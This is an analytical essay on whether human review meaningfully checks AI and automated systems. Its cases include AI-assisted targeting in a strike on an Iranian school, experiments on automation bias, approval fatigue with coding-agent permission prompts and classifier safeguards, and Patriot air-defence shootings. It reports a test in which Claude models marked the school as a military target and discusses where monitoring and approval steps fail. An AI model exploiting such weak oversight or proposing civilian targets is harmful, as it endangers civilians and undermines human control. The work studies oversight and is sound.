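On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. According to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers.

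The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. The investigative group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks, as ProPublica reported. An official quoted by Michigan Public (2026) said a preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, but by late September the military had not officially acknowledged responsibility.

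It is harder to establish why the missiles hit a school. Investigators sent their findings to CENTCOM in April, according to Egypt Independent. In October, advisers to the defence secretary were planning to withhold the final report until at least after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

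The error reportedly began years before the war. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. By 2017 new walls and entrances separated it from the compound, and a satellite picture from 2018 showed a football pitch and play markings. Some American analysts noticed the changes in 2019, but they recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database continued to list the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The New York Times reported that targeting staff used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school, which is difficult to reconcile with the 2018 picture.

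Analysts had found the relevant fact, but it never reached the people who had to check the target. Officials told Bloomberg that nobody caught the error later because the administration's order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, and the Pentagon had cut the teams that work on protecting civilians. They also said some CENTCOM staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

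Other sources blame people, not AI, for the strike on a school in Iran. Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026), a summary of a Semafor article, reports that in March former military officials and others familiar with the operation blamed human intelligence failures. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* called the initial speculation about AI wrong.

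The two explanations are compatible. If the staff skipped a check because they thought Maven would do it, then people made the mistake and their trust in the software helped to cause it. However, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". Better alerts would help staff who had wrongly assumed that the software would warn them, but would do little for staff who saw the warnings and ignored them.

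Three important facts remain unknown:

- Whether Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target. The site had been in the database for years, so a planner could have taken it from there without any AI.
- Whether the officer who approved the strike looked at a recent picture of the site.
- Whether the strike would have gone ahead without AI, given the same database and the same deadline.

The public reporting does not show that an AI system decided to attack the school, as The New Indian Express stresses.

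After the strike, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. It still cannot correct the main database. These changes may catch another error like the one at Minab, but they also give analysts another software output to rely on.

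In a later experiment, Vals, a company that tests AI models, gave several models satellite pictures of the Minab site from 2024 and 2025, in which the wall around the school was visible, and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 per cent of trials when the researchers told it that the pictures were real, more often than any other model, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. Anthropic called the results unacceptable. The test does not establish that any of these models contributed to the strike. Asking a model to find targets beside a military compound also encourages it to mark something, and it might do better if asked whether a particular building was a school.

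### How many reviewers a list of targets needs

The number of people needed to review targets follows from a simple formula:

reviewers needed = targets per day × minutes per review ÷ minutes each reviewer works per day

Two thousand targets in 96 hours is 500 a day. At 30 minutes per target, reviewing them takes 15,000 minutes a day. If each reviewer spends eight hours a day, or 480 minutes, only checking targets, the work requires 32 reviewers. The table shows how the number of reviewers changes with the length of the review and the number of targets.

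| Time per target | Reviewers for 500 targets a day | Reviewers for 5,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 | 4 |
| 3 minutes | 4 | 32 |
| 30 minutes | 32 | 313 |
| 4 hours | 250 | 2,500 |

When software multiplies the number of proposed targets by ten, an army can hire ten times as many reviewers, leave most of the proposals unused or shorten each review. If the same 32 reviewers check every target, the time for each falls from 30 minutes to about three, even if no one orders a lower standard.

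Hiring more reviewers does not help if one commander has to approve every strike personally. Even if she worked 24 hours without a break, she would have just under three minutes for each of 500 targets and about 17 seconds for each of 5,000. She can delegate the decision to more officers, but then more people can authorise a strike.

More proposed targets also lead to more mistaken approvals, even if reviewers catch the same share of errors. If software proposes 500 targets a day, 10 per cent of them are wrong and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors, ten bad targets are approved each day. At 5,000 proposals a day, 100 are.

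These figures are not an estimate of how long American officers spent on each target in Iran. Staff may have reviewed many of the 2,000 targets long before the war, and they presumably spent time on targets they rejected. But staff have to repeat old reviews when a site may have changed. Planners reportedly added hundreds of new locations to lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war, and the files on each target contained large amounts of intelligence, some of it several years old, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*.

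Armies often want this speed. In 2025 British forces tested a prototype targeting system called ASGARD in Estonia, and its promoters said it could cut the targeting process from hours or days to minutes. The law of war requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on the time available. Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot use time pressure it created itself to excuse skipping a precaution. This argument seems right for a planned campaign, in which the attacker chooses how many targets to strike on the first day. It is weaker for troops under fire, who may have only minutes whatever software they use.

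### Approving a score or a list

Suppose an officer sees a name, the software's score of 87 out of 100 and a button marked "approve". She is in the loop, but she knows only the person's name and score. If she approves everyone who scores above 80, whoever chose that threshold has made the real decision. Her approval adds only a delay and a signature, since a program could apply the same rule.

She has authorised the strike without judging whether the person is a lawful target. To judge that, she would need some of the evidence behind the score and enough time to find a reason to refuse. The Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional human rights commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," as quoted in Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

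Lists are more difficult, because commanders have good reasons to approve targets in groups. A general who signs a list of 200 targets may rely on analysts and lawyers who examined each one. This delegation can work if a particular person has checked each entry and can answer for it. If nobody examined one building on the list, the general has approved a list containing a building that nobody judged to be a lawful target.

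Saying that a person is "in the loop" hides the difference between approving a day's strikes and approving each target. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, points out in *The End of the Loop* that whether a person is in the loop depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps the car a set distance from the one in front, is in the loop if the process is the whole journey, but on the loop if it is only the control of speed and distance. By the same reasoning, the general is in the loop for the day's strikes, while no one may be in the loop for a particular building.

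Spending more time on each target helps only if the reviewer can check information that does not come from the same source as the proposal. An officer who spent an hour on the Minab file might still have approved the strike if every document in it came from the outdated database. To catch the error, she would have needed a recent picture or the analysts' note from 2019.

Records can show whether approvers are exercising judgement. Suppose again that 10 per cent of proposals are wrong and that the errors are independent. The chance that 50 proposals in a row contain no error is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5 per cent, so an officer who approves 50 in a row has almost certainly approved at least one bad target. One such run could be bad luck or a single missed error, but an officer who approves thousands of proposals and never rejects any is not working as a check on the software, however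 long she spends on each.

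## Whether people who approve also check

Approval records can identify an officer who never rejects anything, but they do not show how many bad proposals a more careful officer would have caught. Measuring that requires knowing which proposals were bad. Researchers know this in an experiment because they choose when the machine gives wrong advice.

### Automation bias and justified trust

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. Someone makes an error of commission by following a wrong output, as when an analyst accepts the label "warehouse" on a picture of a school. Someone makes an error of omission by failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. The staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence before the strike on Minab risked this second kind of error.

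Relying on a machine without checking it is often reasonable. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as relying on a decision aid more than its reliability warrants, so a high approval rate is not enough to diagnose it. Suppose a program identifies aircraft correctly 95 per cent of the time, and an analyst working alone does so 80 per cent of the time. She will be right more often if she accepts every answer than if she uses only her own judgement, so her trust is justified unless she has a practical way to spot the program's mistakes.

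People can also trust a machine too little. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people reject a machine's output despite evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgement. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

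### When review helps

A reviewer removes some of the machine's errors and adds some of her own. If every mistake is equally bad, review helps when

share of errors caught × (1 − machine accuracy) > share of correct outputs overturned × machine accuracy

A machine that is right 95 per cent of the time gives 950 correct answers and 50 errors in 1,000 outputs. The table shows what four hypothetical reviewers would do with these outputs.

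| Reviewer | Errors removed | Errors added | Wrong outputs after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Catches 60% of errors, overturns 2% of correct outputs | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| Catches 60% of errors, overturns 4% of correct outputs | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| Overturns 10% of outputs at random | 5 | 95 | 140 |

Correct outputs outnumber errors by 19 to 1, so review reduces errors only if the share of errors the reviewer catches is more than 19 times the share of correct outputs she overturns. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, it has to be more than 99 times as large. So the more accurate the machine, the more selective the reviewer has to be. But more accurate machines also seem to make people less careful. A 2016 review of experiments, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was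 consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

However, mistakes are rarely equally harmful. If wrongly approving a strike is ten times as harmful as wrongly refusing one, the 50 errors without review count as 500 units of harm. The reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors and overturns 4 per cent of correct outputs leaves 20 errors and adds 38 wrong refusals, for a total of 238 units. She more than halves the harm, even though she increases the number of mistakes. The reviewer who overturns outputs at random still increases the harm, to 545 units.

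### The aircraft experiments

Horowitz and Kahn ran their experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Japan. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each one belonged to their own military or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each picture.

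In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right, whether it came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and whether they described this adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, people with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers interpret this pattern as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI but not enough to see its limits.

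The curve measures how readily people followed the AI, including when they switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so it doesn't measure automation bias. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice from a system that had supposedly been tested extensively.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which a participant could work out the answer from the picture.

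Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and this mistake was impossible. The model predicts that, when the AI was wrong, cadets would follow the AI's advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

The difference is large, but its cause is unclear. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the public 52 per cent, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and AI background. They could not adjust for everything else that distinguishes people who apply to West Point and get in. The public had also answered three years earlier.

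Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. That conclusion looks doubtful, because the 45 per cent probably includes many rounds in which a participant had already given the correct answer, saw the AI agree and kept it. The paper says the count covers rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and gives a total of 1,592. But 702 people each had five easier rounds, and AI advice appeared in four rounds out of nine, which should produce only about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice of any kind.

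Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but the participants were cadets, not serving officers. They looked at ten pictures in a survey of about 12 minutes. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants who received no recommendation had no chance to revise their answer. Evidence from actual targeting is weaker still. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports that reviews of Lavender's targets lasted seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

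### Professionals choosing applicants

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested people on a task closer to their own jobs. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan.

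The applicants were real people from an earlier stage, in which 528 participants had added up numbers for five minutes and played a game where they decided how much borrowed money to pay back. The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted how well an applicant would do. They paid the professionals based on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

One group of professionals worked alone. Another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

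Participants followed the two AIs equally often, but didn't follow either very much. Even when the AI's overall grade favoured one applicant by two points, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but they earned no more than the people who worked alone.

Yet the generic AI changed whom they chose. Professionals working alone somewhat favoured women, while those using the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared but a nationality bias remained. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one.

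Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias, which fits how seldom they took the advice. But they also absorbed a bias that the researchers had warned them about, so rejecting much of the advice did not protect them from the bad part of it. They lacked selectivity, which the calculation above shows to be essential. Gaube and colleagues call such selectivity "appropriate reliance", which means intervening when an output is wrong and trusting the system when it works well.

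In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals explained some of the difficulty. They saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

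### Permission prompts in coding agents

Software developers now make far more approval decisions than participants in these experiments did. A coding agent is a program that reads files, runs commands and edits code on a developer's computer. By default, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, has asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. The developer sees each proposed action, such as deleting a folder, and approves or refuses it.

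Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week. An agent that asked for permission every three minutes would send the average user 400 requests a week. People stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026. A perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97 out of 100 requests were harmless, so the figure does not prove that users are careless. Some refusals are also unrelated to safety, because the developer wants the work done another way.

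A more informative test used commands known to be dangerous. Testers stopped 143 of 1,053 of them, or 13.6 per cent, according to the software blog Hyrax. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains that fall, but testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even at the start. Many may not have recognised the danger, or may have cared less than they would have about their own files.

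*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, suggests why fresh reviewers also struggle. A user has to supervise the agent while trying to finish her own work. To judge one command, she has to remember the agent's plan and past actions and predict the command's effects. Agents produce this material faster than anyone can read it. Careless approval may also have lasting effects, because developers train many AI systems on human feedback and could reinforce actions that people approved without checking.

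Hyrax reports that people reject an agent's plans 39 per cent of the time, much more often than they reject its individual commands, and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through prompts by reflex. That may be true, but a plan is also the natural place to ask for something different, so many of these rejections may be ordinary changes of mind. An agent may also depart from a plan after it is approved, yet Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's later actions.

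Many users stop approving individual steps. New users let the agent approve everything automatically in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent, according to a Blockchain News summary of a study by Anthropic. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to watch the agent and step in instead of approving each step. The figures do not show how many of these interruptions prevented harm, and people who reach 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start.

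On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for its individual and team subscriptions. In auto mode, a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and risky ones, checks each action and lets most of them go ahead without asking the developer. Large companies and customers who use the model through cloud services still have to turn auto mode on themselves.

### The 711 warnings at Citigroup

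People can also approve something after a machine has correctly warned them about it. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. He entered 58 million in the field for the number of units instead of the value, which created a basket worth $444 billion.

The software displayed 711 warnings in a single pop-up window, according to notices that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority published in May 2024. The window showed only the first 18 lines unless the trader scrolled down. He could dismiss the whole list without reading it, and he did.

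Other controls automatically blocked $255 billion of the order. The remaining $189 billion went to a program designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. The program had sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges when the trader cancelled the order. The two regulators fined Citigroup's London broker a total of £61.6 million. They criticised the lack of a hard block, which would have rejected the entire order without letting the trader click through.

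The cause of the trader's mistake resembles approval fatigue. Traders often see warnings about legitimate orders, and a list of 711 warnings doesn't show which one matters. A single message stating that the order was worth $444 billion would probably have stopped him, even though it would have contained less information. The mistake was not automation bias, because he ignored the machine's advice instead of following it.

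### Article 14 and Article 22

European law relies on human review in two places. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give her own view and contest the decision.

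Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Europe's data protection authorities say a token human approval does not take a decision outside the rule. Their guidance requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. Otherwise, a bank could avoid the rule by paying a clerk to approve every score. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score, even though the lender formally makes the choice.

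Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates how people review high-risk AI systems, which include software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Manufacturers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias.

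Awareness may not be enough, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study knew that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, and it changed their choices anyway. Mitchell and colleagues object more broadly that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at each decision.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer caught only 13.6 per cent of errors, as the testers of Claude Code did, two working independently would together catch about 25 per cent. They would catch fewer if each assumed the other was checking.

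These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

### Remedies that people have tried

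The most striking figures support reducing the number of prompts. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent, and did not get worse as the session went on. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The company sells the product and benefits when customers leave it running for hours, so an independent test would be useful.

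The classifier still let 116 dangerous commands through. Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that this can happen when the user's intention is unclear or the classifier has too little information about the computer system. The classifier may also block harmless actions. This usually does little harm, because the agent can try another approach, and if it keeps getting blocked, the user eventually gets a prompt. These results show that software can stop more dangerous commands than tired people do, but not whether people examine the few remaining prompts more carefully.

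Another remedy is to make reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. This should reduce anchoring, the tendency to agree with an answer seen before forming a view. Participants in both aircraft experiments answered first, and the young members of the public still followed wrong advice in about 18 per cent of cases. Nobody in those experiments saw the advice first, so the results do not show how much answering first helped. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically and verify the output independently. Explanations of the machine's reasoning can backfire if they are too simple or too demanding. Independent judgement also requires the reviewer to do the task herself, so the machine saves her little time.

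The evidence for training comes mainly from West Point, where cadets learn about AI and its responsible use. Their error rate was less than half the public's, but the training was not randomly assigned. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate background in AI relied on it more than people with almost none, so a short course might increase reliance before it improves judgement.

Training also did little to stop cadets from relying on uninformative claims about accuracy in the aircraft experiments. Cadets followed advice nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the comparable public hardly reacted to the description. Kahn and colleagues count this in the cadets' favour, and it was sensible given what they knew. But the researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random whatever the description, so the description gave the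 cadets no information about its accuracy. A buyer who trusts a manufacturer's test results would be in the same position if those results did not apply to her conditions.

Better interfaces can relieve some of the tedium of reviewing. Faas and colleagues made six changes to the interface that their eight tutors used to review an AI learning assistant. A filter let the tutors choose which conversations to concentrate on, which made the work more stimulating, and a feature for sharing cases with other tutors gave them a sense of community. The tutors remained unsure whether their corrections had any effect. The study measured how they experienced the work, so it does not show whether they caught more errors.

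Organisations can also plant known errors among the real cases, as airports do when they project images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. The test of dangerous commands in Claude Code used the same approach to measure how well people check. Planted errors might also improve checking, since people seem to be more careful with a machine when they see it make mistakes, but the Claude Code test did not examine that.

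An army could test how well its officers catch errors by adding known bad targets to its lists. If officers stopped 40 out of 50, the army could estimate that they catch about 80 per cent of similar errors, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 89 per cent. The planted targets would have to resemble the software's actual mistakes, and someone would have to remove the ten that officers approved before the list went to a crew.

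## Supervision with the power to veto

Some systems act unless a supervisor vetoes the action. Her silence counts as consent whether she agrees with the action, has not noticed it, suspects a mistake but is not sure, or is still reaching for the button.

To stop a wrong action, a supervisor with a veto has to notice it, recognise that it is wrong and act in time. Suppose she notices 80 per cent of a system's actions, recognises 70 per cent of the wrong ones she notices and acts in time in 90 per cent of cases. She then stops about half of the wrong actions (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9). If the system needed her approval instead, about 22 per cent of wrong actions would go ahead because she noticed them, failed to see the error and approved them in time. But 28 per cent of the right actions would be blocked because she didn't notice them or was too late. A ship's missile defence that needed approval would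 therefore leave more than a quarter of incoming missiles unopposed, which is the main reason navies and armies accept a veto there instead.

### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes

An air defence system detects an object by radar, works out its speed and course, classifies it, ranks it against other threats and fires a missile or gun. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 such systems, distinguishes two main modes. In manual mode, an operator authorises each launch and manages the engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires on anything that meets criteria people programmed beforehand, and the operator can only watch and abort.

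Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence battery, has a semi-automatic mode and an automatic one. In semi-automatic mode the computer does much of the work, but nothing launches until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode Patriot fires unless the operator halts it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. This description comes from *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

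Official descriptions of other systems often blur the difference between approval and veto. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun used as a warship's last defence, can fire by itself in automatic mode. In 2014 the British government told the House of Lords that a human has to authorise weapons release even with Phalanx. Both statements can be true if switching on automatic mode counts as authorising whatever the gun then does. The crew of Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, has seconds to accept or override the plan the system calculates, according to a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that Bode and Watts quote. This description leaves unclear what happens if the crew does neither. Aegis, which links a warship's radars, computers and missiles, can run automatically in some circumstances, but officers can also keep the decision to fire.

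People far from the crew often decide which mode the crew uses. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was that units should not use automatic mode. Engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping a nuclear attack at the edge of space, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, where many more objects can be mistaken for a missile. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because operators could not control each step of such fast engagements. Hawley writes that the apparent success persuaded the Army to rely on the mode. He had warned against this in a 1992 paper.

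### The interception time budget

A missile that appears on radar 20 kilometres away takes about 67 seconds to arrive at 300 metres a second, and about 22 seconds at 900 metres a second. The crew has much less time than that to decide, because the interceptor also needs time to reach the missile.

In this hypothetical example, the interceptor averages 600 metres a second and has to hit the missile at least 2 kilometres from the ship. The system needs 10 seconds to track and classify the missile and 2 seconds to launch the interceptor.

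| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the missile is 2 km away | 60.0 s | 20.0 s |
| Tracking and classification | −10.0 s | −10.0 s |
| Launch | −2.0 s | −2.0 s |
| Interceptor's flight over 2 km | −3.3 s | −3.3 s |
| Left for a person to notice, decide and act | 44.7 s | 4.7 s |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the operator's time to decide to about a tenth, from 45 seconds to less than five, because the other delays stay the same. An operator can check a second source and ask another ship in 45 seconds, but in less than five she can do little more than agree with the system.

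In automatic mode the launcher would fire at the faster missile 12 seconds after detection, and the interceptor would meet it about six seconds later. A supervisor who saw the classification as soon as it appeared would have about eight seconds to stop the attack, if she could still abort the interceptor in flight. If the missile came over the horizon only 10 kilometres away, a system with these delays would fire too late even if no person were involved. Short-range systems therefore work faster. Bode and Watts report response times of around six seconds for several of them, including the Goalkeeper and the Crotale.

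The consequences of each mistake also matter. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) on the 2003 invasion of Iraq, failing to launch an interceptor could lead to thousands of deaths, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. If a missile would kill 1,000 people and an aircraft carries two, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance that the target is a missile exceeds 2 in 1,002, or about 0.2 per cent. This assumes that the interceptor always hits.

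The argument for firing by default is much weaker when the missile threatens fewer people. An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar and mainly endangers the people near that radar. If it would kill ten of them, the chance that the target is a missile has to exceed 2 in 12, or about 17 per cent, to justify firing. Patriot misidentified the first aircraft it shot down in 2003 as an anti-radiation missile.

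### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. A symbol on the battery's display had indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, and received no reply. The battery's crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

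The Royal Air Force's inquiry found many causes. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover the types in use around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado matched them as it began its descent. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted IFF mode if someone had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked apart from its headquarters, though people still operated it.

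The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if this crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led Patriot to reclassify it. FlightGlobal describes the operators as newly trained, which is consistent with the Ministry of Defence's statement that they were fully trained. The Ministry adds that their training had not focused on spotting false alarms.

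Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The British inquiry gives them about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives them less than 10 seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from classification to the aircraft's destruction, which includes the missile's flight. The first two figures are hard to reconcile unless they are measured from different moments. The crew would have had time for a radio call in one minute, but not in 10 seconds.

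It is also unclear whether the crew approved this launch or failed to veto it. The British summary states that the crew launched the missile but does not specify Patriot's operating mode. Hawley's later account implies that the system was in automatic mode.

After this shooting, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. This in effect added an approval step, though it was not obvious that making a launcher ready meant approving a launch.

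On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. By Hawley's account, the officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Nathan White. The officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

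An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this judgment hindsight because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that US Central Command took more than 20 months to release its investigation. White's father, a former combat pilot, told reporters that he did not hold the operators responsible. Central Command had already concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

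Operators had some reason to trust Patriot. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted about 60 Patriot fire units and 41,000 coalition flights in Iraq, so the radars may have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. If they made four million and two led to shootings, that is one serious error per two million observations. But American units fired on only 11 targets, and two of those, or 18 per cent, were friendly. A system can be very reliable overall even when many of its rare alarms are false, so an operator who sees a missile symbol needs to know how often such symbols are wrong.

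### What changed after the Patriot inquiries

In the quickest change, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this largely took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

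The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over Patriot's main actions, repairing the IFF system and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. It accepted that the largely automatic design would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly flights had outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The Army later taught crews to question Patriot's classifications. It also tried out a larger coordination centre at battalion level because it had recognised that two people in a van were too few to run an engagement.

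These reforms did not remove the problem. Hawley's 2007 report described simulated shootings of friendly aircraft as still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of new software and the coordination centre. Ten years later he wrote that they still happened in tests when events did not follow the script. Hawley has a stake in this account because he helped to design the reforms and had predicted the accidents. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised how the Army had trained crews to trust the system.

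### USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg

More human control might not have saved the two aircraft. On 3 July 1988, officers on the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes decided to fire on what they took to be an Iranian F-14 fighter. It was Iran Air Flight 655, and all 290 people on board died.

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner appeared on its radar at 10:47, and its captain decided to fire at 10:51. Fourteen months earlier, the captain of USS Stark had held his fire as an Iraqi aircraft approached, and the aircraft's attack killed 37 of his sailors. The US Navy loosened its rules for opening fire in response.

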